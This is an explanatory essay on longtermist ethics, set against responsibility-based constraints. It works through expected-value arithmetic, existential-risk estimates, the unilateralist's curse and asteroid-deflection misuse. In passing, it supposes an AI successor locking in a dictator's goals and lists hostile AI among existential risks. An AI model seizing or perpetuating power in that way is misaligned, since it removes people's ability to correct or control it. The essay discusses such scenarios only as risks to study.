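# Planning for very large outcomes and the ethics of responsibility

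## What do the two approaches disagree about?

Humanity could last for a very long time, and some moral philosophers conclude that shaping its future, above all by preventing human extinction, is among the most important things anyone can do. Others object that large attempts to steer the future often do harm, or that people are responsible for what they themselves do and risk, whatever the attempt might achieve.

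Suppose a foundation has $200 million to spend, and its staff propose using aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The particles would cool the planet to prevent extreme warming from causing a global catastrophe. The staff think the programme would probably lower the risk of catastrophe, but they concede that it might raise the risk. For example, a war could ground the aircraft, and the warming that the particles had masked would return within a few years. Even if everything goes to plan, rainfall will shift, farmers in some regions will lose their harvests, and about ten thousand people will die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody has asked the people who would be harmed whether they agree to the programme.

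The invented case is modelled on a real technique, stratospheric aerosol injection. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, could not determine whether the technique would turn out worse than warming itself, and they judged heavy reliance on it imprudent for now. *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk* starts from the assumption, controversial by its own account, that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) matters overwhelmingly. On that assumption the technique looks more attractive, since it could remove the environmental existential risks of climate change, which the paper puts at arguably around 1 per cent. Philanthropies have already spent or committed $203 million for work on solar geoengineering, according to SRM360's *Who funds work on solar geoengineering* (2026), and three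 donors supplied just over half of what philanthropies had given through 2025.

### Counting outcomes

A consequentialist would begin by comparing what happens with the programme and what happens without it. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only according to how good their outcomes are, or how good one can expect them to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference between these two versions with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, only for the teenager to die when the bus has a freak accident. If only actual outcomes count, Alice acted wrongly, though some who accept this say she is blameless. Other consequentialists judge her act by the results that were foreseeable or likely when she bought the ticket. Like Alice, the foundation has to decide before it knows how things will turn out, so it can use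 only the forward-looking version.

The usual tool is expected value. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which is also how Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference site, defines expected consequences. Let the starting risk be a 1 per cent chance that warming kills everyone, and invent the rest. The staff see a 70 per cent chance that the programme lowers the risk by 0.2 of a percentage point, a 20 per cent chance that it changes nothing, and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 0.5 of a point. The expected change is then

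(0.7 × −0.2) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.5) = −0.09 of a percentage point.

With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 7.2 million lives saved in expectation, against ten thousand lost to the failed rains, so on these figures the consequentialist accepts that loss.

The sum leaves out everyone not yet born, and many people who favour such programmes think most of the value lies in those future lives. A plague that killed half the world would be a horror, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. One that killed everybody would also prevent every later generation from existing. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority; strong versions call it the most important one. Mogensen explains in *Staking Our Future* that, on a strong version, one could make a wide class of decisions by ranking the options by their possible effects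 after some distant date, such as the year 2312, and in many cases effectively ignore the three centuries in between.

That is a claim about which option is best. Whether one ought to choose the best option is a separate question, as Mogensen insists. Someone can accept that the cooling programme has the better prospects, even counting the far future, and still hold that the foundation should not fund it.

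### Limits on what one may do

Most people who would say so hold views that we can call responsibility-based ethics. On these views, what an agent does, risks and must answer for matters morally, in addition to the value of the outcome. Many people who hold such views believe in side constraints, Robert Nozick's term for limits on what one may do to others that apply even when breaking them would produce a better outcome.

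The standard illustration is a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs and a sixth, in hospital for routine tests, whose organs would save them all. Killing the sixth would leave four more people alive, but most people find the idea abominable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the five are dying because somebody tried to murder them. The operation would then reduce killings as well as deaths, yet most people still think the surgeon may not do it, which suggests they aren't simply counting a killing as worse than an ordinary death. A side constraint limits each person's own conduct, and an agent who tries to minimise violations of it across the world has misunderstood it.

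Such constraints usually rely on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. People who draw the distinction generally hold that doing harm is harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a test from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a side track where five others stand. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, the bystander could do either, but it seems clear that he must not turn the trolley. Warren Quinn, another defender of the distinction, adds that the claim is only about how much it takes to justify an act, which critics often miss. Letting someone die without justification may therefore be just as bad as killing someone without justification.

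Back at the foundation, declining the proposal would at worst allow a catastrophe, while accepting it would help to cause deaths among the farmers. It may seem to follow that responsibility-based ethics forbids the grant. That is too quick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sorts such views by what they prohibit, and the programme fares differently under each:

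- Some philosophers prohibit intending harm, even as a means. The foundation foresees the farmers' deaths and does not intend them, so a good enough result might justify the grant.
- Others prohibit causing harm. Here a good deal turns on whether a funder causes what its grantees do or merely enables it, since several of these philosophers treat enabling more leniently.
- Others again prohibit using people without their consent. The surgeon needs the sixth patient's body. The cooling programme needs nothing from the farmers, and would work just as well if no one lived under the altered rains.

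So a defender of constraints could approve the programme, though many would want to know far more about the farmers first.

### The senses of "responsibility"

Both camps want the foundation to act responsibly, but they often mean different things by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* illustrates two senses of the word with a ship's captain. After a shipwreck, people say the captain was responsible, meaning that he is to blame for something he did or neglected. He was also responsible before the voyage, in the sense that the ship's safety was in his charge. Blame concerns past acts, while having charge of something concerns the future and comes with a role or relationship, such as being a parent.

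People are also responsible for results they could have foreseen, whether or not they did. A father who carelessly feeds his children rotten meat is responsible for making them ill, even though he didn't mean to. Max Weber's "ethics of responsibility", which asked politicians to attend to the facts and to the consequences of their actions, fits this view and is rather closer to the planners' approach than its name suggests. Consequentialists also use the idea. Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, argues that any theory of right action must be limited to what an agent could reasonably be responsible for. On any sensible theory, someone who sees a stranger drowning miles away through a telescope does no wrong by failing to teleport to the pond. Mason notes that many consequentialists go further and exclude whatever the agent could not know or control.

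The two camps disagree most sharply about the remaining sense of responsibility, a special answerability for one's own acts. The surgeon answers for a killing he commits in a way that he does not answer for killings he fails to stop. Bernard Williams accused consequentialists of erasing this difference. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* also covers Samuel Scheffler's argument that the difference is part of morality itself. Scheffler argues that people who hold themselves to any moral requirement take charge of their own conduct, and so already accept a special responsibility for what they do.

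These senses can support opposite decisions by the foundation. If people now alive have charge of humanity's future, as Hans Jonas thought, then refusing to act on a serious threat looks irresponsible. If the foundation is specially answerable for the deaths that its money helps to cause, paying looks irresponsible. Two people can make these opposing charges of irresponsibility without contradicting each other, because they use the word in different senses. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and traces several common disputes to the relations among them.

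A person can owe compensation without deserving blame. Most people think a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop should contribute towards the loss, even though he has done nothing blameworthy. The foundation might likewise owe the farmers a great deal even if funding the programme was the right decision. But a plan to pay them afterwards does not settle whether anyone was entitled to expose them to the danger.

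### Three disputes

Large interventions are deliberate acts or programmes meant to change the course of a whole society or of humanity. Much of the argument about them mixes three separate questions: whether they work, whether they are permissible when they work, and who may carry them out.

Two people with identical moral views can disagree about whether the cooling programme would work. If the chance of backfire rises above about 23 per cent, the chance of success falls by the same amount, and the foundation's other figures stay the same, the programme raises the expected risk of catastrophe. A consequentialist who cares only about human survival should then refuse to fund it. It is hard to see what evidence would reliably distinguish a 10 per cent chance from a 25 per cent chance for a programme that nobody has ever run. A good part of the opposition to large plans rests on doubts like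 this and doesn't depend on side constraints.

Even if everyone accepted the figure of 7.2 million lives, the farmers could still object. They never agreed to bear the danger, and they may think that the size of the benefit to others does not settle what anyone may do to them. A consequentialist will count their losses in full but weigh them against the gains. A believer in side constraints thinks that some objections have a force that does not depend on that comparison, so better climate models would not narrow the disagreement.

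Suppose further that the farmers accept the risk in return for generous payment. An unelected private foundation would still be adjusting the temperature of the whole planet. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) lists among its open questions who should control outdoor research and use, from the local to the international level, and who should pay for damage if something goes wrong. It also reports that between 2024 and 2026 many US state legislatures introduced bills to prohibit or strictly regulate such work. Someone might well accept the programme if it were run by a body that most governments had authorised, but reject it if it were run by a foundation, even with the same particles and risks.

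Because the questions are separate, a person can agree with the planners on one and disagree on another. Suppose a climate scientist, a lawyer and a diplomat all vote against the grant. The scientist thinks the programme would be permissible if it worked but is fairly sure it would not, and would be persuaded by a successful trial. The lawyer trusts the scientists completely but holds that the farmers have a veto, and would be persuaded by the farmers' consent. The diplomat has no objection to the science or the ethics but wants the money to go to a treaty organisation, and would support a different applicant.

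The labels also sort people less neatly than they seem to. Consequentialists believe that only consequences bear on right and wrong, but people who reject that claim can care about consequences too. Many defenders of side constraints would save a larger group over a smaller one when they can do so without wronging anybody, and they can want the foundation's calculations done properly. Similarly, people who oppose a large plan may still care about preventing extinction. One of the two researchers who called heavy reliance on aerosols imprudent worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A person may reject the programme because it could make extinction more likely, or because they want to reduce the danger without putting unwilling third parties at risk. And someone who believes that the living are responsible for humanity's future may count preventing its end among their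 strictest duties without ever calculating an expected value.

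## Why plan for very large outcomes?

The foundation's figure of 7.2 million lives counts only people already alive. Suppose the staff now add the people who would live later if humanity survives, and estimate their number at a hundred trillion (10¹⁴), which many longtermists would consider cautious. The same cut of 0.09 of a percentage point then saves 90 billion lives in expectation, and ten thousand deaths from failed rains are a tiny number in comparison.

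In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from the observation that an enormous number of people could live in the future, even on conservative estimates. They add the moral claim that all the consequences of an act matter, and matter equally whenever they happen. A child who dies of a plague in the year 3000 loses as much as a child who dies of one next year. The argument also requires that people alive today can change the prospects of those who come later. Much of the dispute is over that claim, though some philosophers also doubt that one may add up the interests of people who might never exist.

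### Safety before speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, a fully settled supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the figure would rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second. For Bostrom, it matters only that the numbers are huge.

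Bostrom thinks this argument favors reducing the risk of extinction over developing technology as fast as possible, though he admits that it seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up or slow down settlement by decades at most, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If a settled supercluster would last for a billion years, raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of settlement. Bostrom therefore thinks that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of over ten million years to gain that one point.

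The conclusion is weaker for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For that person, the loss from extinction would be about 40 years from each of the six billion lives in progress when Bostrom wrote. He ranks that loss alongside poverty and disease, as very important but not dominant. He adds that a few people now alive might, with advances in medicine, live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, and that even a 1 per cent chance of this could make the stakes astronomical on this view too. But the technology would have to arrive before those people died, so someone who holds this view would have to weigh speed against safety.

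Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned the utilitarian conclusion into a rule he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule need not compare one good future with another. The paper also contains a calculation that leaves out space settlement and digital minds altogether. It puts the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives. Now reduce the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

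10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

By this calculation, a change in risk far too small to measure has the expected value of saving a hundred million people. That result depends almost entirely on how many people might live in the future, and very little on evidence about what reduces the risk.

### Comparing the far future with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, try to supply that evidence. A version of their paper is also the first chapter after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. They call their thesis axiological strong longtermism, axiology being the study of what makes outcomes better or worse. It has two clauses, which apply to the most important decisions that people face today:

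- Any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Any option close to the best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins a surprisingly long time after the decision, say 100 years. "Benefits" are improvements on wasting the money or time, judged by what the agent knows when deciding. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money when any cause is eligible, and about which career to choose. The thesis is compatible with large near-term benefits, and it does not settle whether anyone is required to choose the best option.

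Greaves and MacAskill think an act today can have very long-lasting expected effects when the world could settle into one of several persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once entered. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would not evolve again. If an act makes the world less likely to enter a bad persistent state, its expected effects last about as long as that state would have. This is their reply to the washing-out hypothesis, which says that an act's effects become harder to predict with time, until the expected difference between doing it and not doing it fades to nothing. They accept that hypothesis for some decisions.

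To show that such acts exist, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a near-term benchmark. These save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would do against three dangers, under three estimates of the expected number of future people. The smallest, 10¹⁴, corresponds to ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because even a slight chance that humanity settles the galaxy adds so many people.

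| Use of $100 | Lives if 10²⁴ future people | Lives if 10¹⁸ | Lives if 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing the risk from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future population, asteroid detection is expected to do far less good per dollar than bednets, and pandemic spending slightly less. Work on AI is expected to do far more, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and they estimate that a well-spent $1 billion would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. The asteroid figures are much better grounded, but they favour asteroid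 detection over bednets only for someone who expects an enormous future population. So a donor has to rely on a speculative estimate either of what the money does or of how many people will ever live.

Greaves and MacAskill have a reply. A society unsure what would help could pay for research into the question, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. For intractability to defeat their thesis, every present option would have to do next to nothing for the far future, and people would have to be nearly certain that no better one will turn up. *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025) is more pessimistic. On its negligibility argument, even if someone could tell that an act was likelier to do good than harm a billion years from now, the odds of the good result would be negligible, because probabilities compound over time. (The paper also doubts that anyone could tell.)

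Even if the estimates are right for the next dollar spent, they may not hold for the trillionth. Greaves and MacAskill think the neglect of these dangers is crucial to their argument, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on reducing them. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

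### Surviving and flourishing

A civilisation could survive for a million years under a cruel government, so someone who wants the future to go well might try to prevent that rather than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligent AI to crush all opposition and then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. That would be a case of lock-in, an event after which particular values or institutions persist for an extremely long time.

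In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) separate the two aims with a simple model. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if it does. Multiplying them gives the approximate value of the future.

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes an 80 per cent chance of survival and, if we survive, a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as feasible, with the chance of survival still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points.

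The example shows how much room there is for improvement, but not where a donor's money would do most good. MacAskill thinks that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one, and he concludes only that the two problems are roughly similar in priority. On his figures, work on flourishing could be up to 36 times less effective at closing its gap and still match work on survival. The ratio depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If the chance of survival were 50 per cent and a surviving future were worth half of the best, solving either problem would gain 25 points.

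Some people think that a surviving civilisation would come close to the best future without help. If they are right, maxipok loses little by treating all surviving futures alike. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three arguments for this kind of view and finds none of them strong: that societies will converge on a near-best form, that moral value has an upper limit, and that the best goods are so much better than the rest that little else matters. Work on flourishing faces a further difficulty, because later generations can usually undo a reform, whereas extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts that an improvement escapes the washing-out objection only if it persists for about as long as extinction would. People also disagree far more about which values should last than about whether humanity should survive.

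### If the danger never passes

Extinction is permanent, but surviving one century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. David Thorstad uses this fact in *High risk, low reward* to argue that reducing existential risk may be much less valuable than longtermists believe, and that their case gets weaker the higher they think the risk is. He reaches this conclusion while accepting expected value and letting longtermists add up everyone's welfare.

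Let each century of human life have the value v, and let humanity face the same risk r of extinction in every century. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999v.

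Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The value of the cut is

fr × v/r = fv.

If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent and the gain is 0.1v. The gain does not depend on r, so halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent. Eliminating this century's risk would gain only v.

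A tenth of a century still contains a billion lives, if a century contains ten billion. But tiny reductions in risk lose most of their value. At a constant 20 per cent risk, Bostrom's hundred million lives become 500, and the foundation's 90 billion become 45 million. The AI spending in the table would save 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as many as bednets, and the pandemic spending would save far fewer than bednets. Thorstad opens a series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, with Bostrom's calculation. In the journal article of the same name (2024), he contends that correcting three common mistakes substantially lowers such estimates, possibly enough to threaten the case for this work.

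Thorstad tries several ways to repair the longtermists' case. Later centuries might be more valuable than this one, because more people could live then, and live better. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, the same 10 per cent cut is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and 49,950v at a risk of 0.2 per cent, so growth mainly helps those who think the risk is low. Alternatively, one act might reduce the risk in every future century, but if the risk starts at 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in all of them gains only five-ninths of v.

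The repair that works is to assume that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later century, the future beyond this century is worth 9,999v. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent raises humanity's chance of reaching that future by two percentage points, which is worth about 200v (0.02 × 9,999v). The same cut was worth 0.1v when the risk stayed high, so the assumption about later centuries multiplies the value of the cut by two thousand.

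The value of the 10 per cent cut depends on both the length of the dangerous period and the level of risk afterwards. The table gives the value for different combinations of the two. Its first column comes from putting a single dangerous century into Thorstad's formula, and the other columns are his.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
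| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The case fails if the period of danger is long. If you faced a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, with a long and happy life to follow if you survived, you would spend heavily on your safety. But if you faced the same daily risk for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you spent, and you might prefer to enjoy the days you had.

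Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate contains a version of the hopeful assumption. It is based on humanity lasting a million years, or ten thousand centuries. Humanity can expect to last that long under a constant risk only if that risk is about 0.01 per cent per century. Anyone who accepts their figure and puts today's risk at 20 per cent must think either that the risk will fall sharply or that there is some chance of a vastly larger future.

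### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad notes that people who think risk is high today generally blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so to expect risk to fall, they need a reason to think humanity will soon learn to manage that technology. Thorstad examines three such reasons.

Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this idea short on detail, so he tests particular virtues, including unity. Governments care mostly about their own citizens, while a united humanity would care about everyone. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so unity would multiply their stake in survival by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4 per cent, the factor would be about twenty-five. Both are far smaller than the factor of two thousand by which risk falls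 when it goes from 20 to 0.01 per cent. The comparison may be unfair to Ord, since it ignores that a united humanity would also have no rival states to attack with engineered plagues, though nobody has shown that unity is coming soon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that people should spend a growing share of their resources on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, under certain conditions, the best allocation of resources eventually drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the strongest arguments available, but he doubts that the model fits the dangers that worry people most, since it treats consumption as the source of danger and those dangers come from technology. Safety research can also backfire: a technique for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards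 it. And even if the best allocation would end the danger, governments may not choose it, because each would rather leave the spending to the others.

Others hope that settling space will make a single disaster less likely to kill everyone. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. Engineered diseases and hostile AI account for much more of the total, and a Martian colony might not be safe from either. Settlements light years apart would be better protected, but they are many millennia away.

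Thorstad sets aside the further possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He says the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. A longtermist who expects AI to transform the world this century could therefore accept all his replies and still think the danger will be short.

His case is also weaker against people who are unsure whether the danger will pass, because an expected-value calculation counts even a small probability that it will. Suppose a donor sees a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent after one dangerous century, and a 99 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent for ever. The 10 per cent cut is then worth about 2.1v, twenty-one times what it is worth if the danger is certain to remain. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely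 case. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their own argument may depend on a controversial treatment of very small probabilities, although 1 per cent is not very small. A donor who distrusts such reasoning could still support some of the same work, because a few ways of reducing existential risk may, as Thorstad allows, be cheap enough to justify for the sake of people now alive.

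## How can a plan to improve the long-run future do net harm?

The foundation's staff estimated, more or less by guesswork, a 10 per cent chance that their cooling programme would raise the risk of catastrophe. A plan can fail for reasons specific to it, such as a war that grounds the aircraft. Critics think large plans also tend to go wrong for general reasons, and if they are right, the staff should have started from a higher figure.

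### Breaking and mending

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill is optimistic about the long run partly because, he observes, people sometimes do good things for their own sake but rarely bad things. Even those who committed the worst atrocities usually had some other goal. He concludes that a future close to the best possible is much more likely than one close to the worst, since hardly anyone would aim at the worst.

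Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the claim about motives but deny that it justifies optimism. Any driver could kill or injure many people tomorrow by ploughing into a crowd, but hardly any could save as many. A living body or an ecosystem depends on many parts working together, so damage to one part can stop the whole, and keeping it going takes constant effort. In technology too, people have built weapons that could do enormous harm, but nobody has built a device that could do as much good.

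A terrible future can come about without anyone wanting it. People favour themselves and those close to them, and in pursuing small benefits for their own side they can easily do much more harm to strangers. They also make mistakes, and if things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, most mistakes will make matters worse. MacAskill himself accepts another reason for pessimism, which is that the worst experiences are more bad than the best are good.

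This argument is most convincing for changes that nobody has chosen for their effects. Random cuts to a living body would nearly always injure it, but surgeons mostly help their patients because they have trained for years and can see how earlier patients fared. Much therefore depends on how well planners can tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose that reviewers consider 100 projects, half of them good, and approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones, which makes 45 good projects and 5 bad ones. If a bad project does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the approved projects do 45 units of good and 50 of harm, so the world ends up slightly worse off despite the reviewers' good record. Halving the rate of mistaken approvals would produce a net gain of 20 units.

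Persson and Savulescu's asymmetry is compatible with deliberate intervention, but it implies that plans need much better checking than most projects get. Plans for the far future are especially hard to check, because someone trying to improve the year 3000 will never find out whether the plan worked, whereas a surgeon usually learns within weeks whether an operation did.

The same asymmetry is also a reason to prevent catastrophes. If a working civilisation is easy to wreck and hard to rebuild, people should take great care to protect it. Persson and Savulescu call its end immeasurably bad, and they propose an ambitious remedy. They think humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make people less partial towards their own. They require the means to be safe and effective, but requiring this doesn't guarantee it. Changing human motivation across the world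 would be a large intervention in a very complicated system, so their warning about side effects and mistakes applies to it too.

### When the most optimistic agent decides

Careful checking by each planner may not be enough to prevent harm if several of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet. All twenty may care only about the common good, but the most optimistic one determines the outcome. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse with more agents, because it becomes more likely that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits. Auctions have a similar problem, since the highest bidder has often overestimated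 what the prize is worth.

Let the true value of the act be −1 on some scale. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if the estimate is above 0, which happens when the error is greater than 1. The probability of that is about 0.159, so each agent refrains with probability 0.841. The probability that at least one of N agents acts is

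1 − 0.841ᴺ.

No agent in the model is selfish or has a biased estimate. A single agent takes the harmful action 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it rises to 58 per cent with five agents, 82 per cent with ten, and 97 per cent with twenty.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If all twenty nations relied on the same faulty climate model, they would tend to be wrong together, and twenty of them would be hardly more dangerous than one. But they would also learn little by consulting each other.

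Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can do this by pooling what they know, by voting, or by leaving the decision to one member, even an arbitrary one such as the tallest. An agent who loses the vote can still believe the majority is wrong, as long as he complies. The table applies the model to five agents, first for a harmful act worth −1 and then for a good act worth +1.

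| Rule for five agents | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

If every agent can block an act, the most pessimistic one decides, and a good act can fail more often than it succeeds. The United Nations Security Council has five members with a veto. Some of their vetoes serve national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect honest differences over what would be good for the world. A rule requiring unanimous consent for large interventions would therefore stop nearly all the harmful ones, but also many that the world needs.

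Agents who cannot communicate can still correct for the unilateralist's curse if each asks how good the act is likely to be given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad acts are equally common, each of four agents should act only if their estimate of the act's value is above 1. This cuts the chance that a harmful act goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent, while a good act still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

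Voting also raises the question of who gets a vote. If only those able to carry out the cooling programme can vote on it, the vote would exclude the farmers. It may also exclude some of the best-informed opponents, such as governments that studied the technique years ago, decided it was a bad idea and never bought the aircraft.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, raises a different objection, based on history. A good deal of progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and he would presumably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies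 pushed people too hard to conform, so that the curse partly made up for it. Both answers are conjectures. Still, the record of mavericks is a poor guide to acts that nobody can undo, because people can drop a wrong scientific theory, whereas Australia still has the descendants of the rabbits that one landowner released in 1859.

### Turning asteroids away, or towards

A project can also do harm after it succeeds, if it creates a tool that somebody else misuses. Sagan and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro made this case about asteroid defence in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994). They estimated that an impact large enough to kill more than a billion people happens about once in 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The most discussed defence was a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid, each nudging it slightly off course. A country that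 can deflect a dangerous asteroid this way can also nudge a harmless one into Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought the second task was harder, but not ten or a hundred times harder. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons would be enough to make the asteroid 1991 OA hit Earth during its 2070 approach.

Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids of roughly this size that cross Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough to be usable. Sagan and Ostro expected a proper survey to find about 2,000, which would mean a usable one every five years at the same rate. The survey that makes defence possible would therefore also give an attacker many more asteroids to choose from.

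An ability to deflect asteroids that completely removed the natural danger would still make the world less safe if the chance of someone using it to cause a comparable impact were above 1 in 5,000 per century, or roughly 1 in 500,000 per year. It is hard to believe any safeguard could be shown to be that reliable. Sagan and Ostro thought the yearly chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk, and recalled that Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945.

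Sagan and Ostro recommended starting a survey immediately but not building a deflection system until somebody finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth. There would probably be decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. Long-period comets, which come from the outer solar system, are an exception because they may give only a few months' warning. Comets of all kinds may account for up to a quarter of the serious danger, but Sagan and Ostro thought the world could not afford a defence against the long-period ones.

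Byers and Boley (2023) report in *Planetary Defence* that astronomers have since found well over 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across. If none of those will hit Earth this century, the remaining natural risk from objects of that size is below 1 in 50,000, and a deflection system built in advance would have to be ten times safer from misuse to be worth having. Byers and Boley add that nobody has settled who would decide on a deflection. One member could block it if the Security Council decided, and one state might act alone if the Council did not, so both failures in the table above could occur.

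The best-developed reply is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. Aiming an asteroid at Earth is harder than deflecting one, because a deflected asteroid can go anywhere else, while an attacker must hit a tiny target in an enormous space. The attack would take months, during which the defenders could see it coming and push the asteroid away. A state with nuclear weapons would gain little from such a slow and indiscriminate weapon, and a group that wanted to kill everyone could try engineered diseases far more cheaply.

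The point about diseases is the most persuasive, because what matters is how much danger the new tool adds to existing dangers. An asteroid would not make someone more dangerous if they would rather use a virus. But Founders Pledge concedes that military bureaucracies sometimes build weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, and that the danger may grow if people settle the solar system. It also calls the chance of misuse low without giving a figure, and a low chance could easily be greater than 1 in 500,000 a year.

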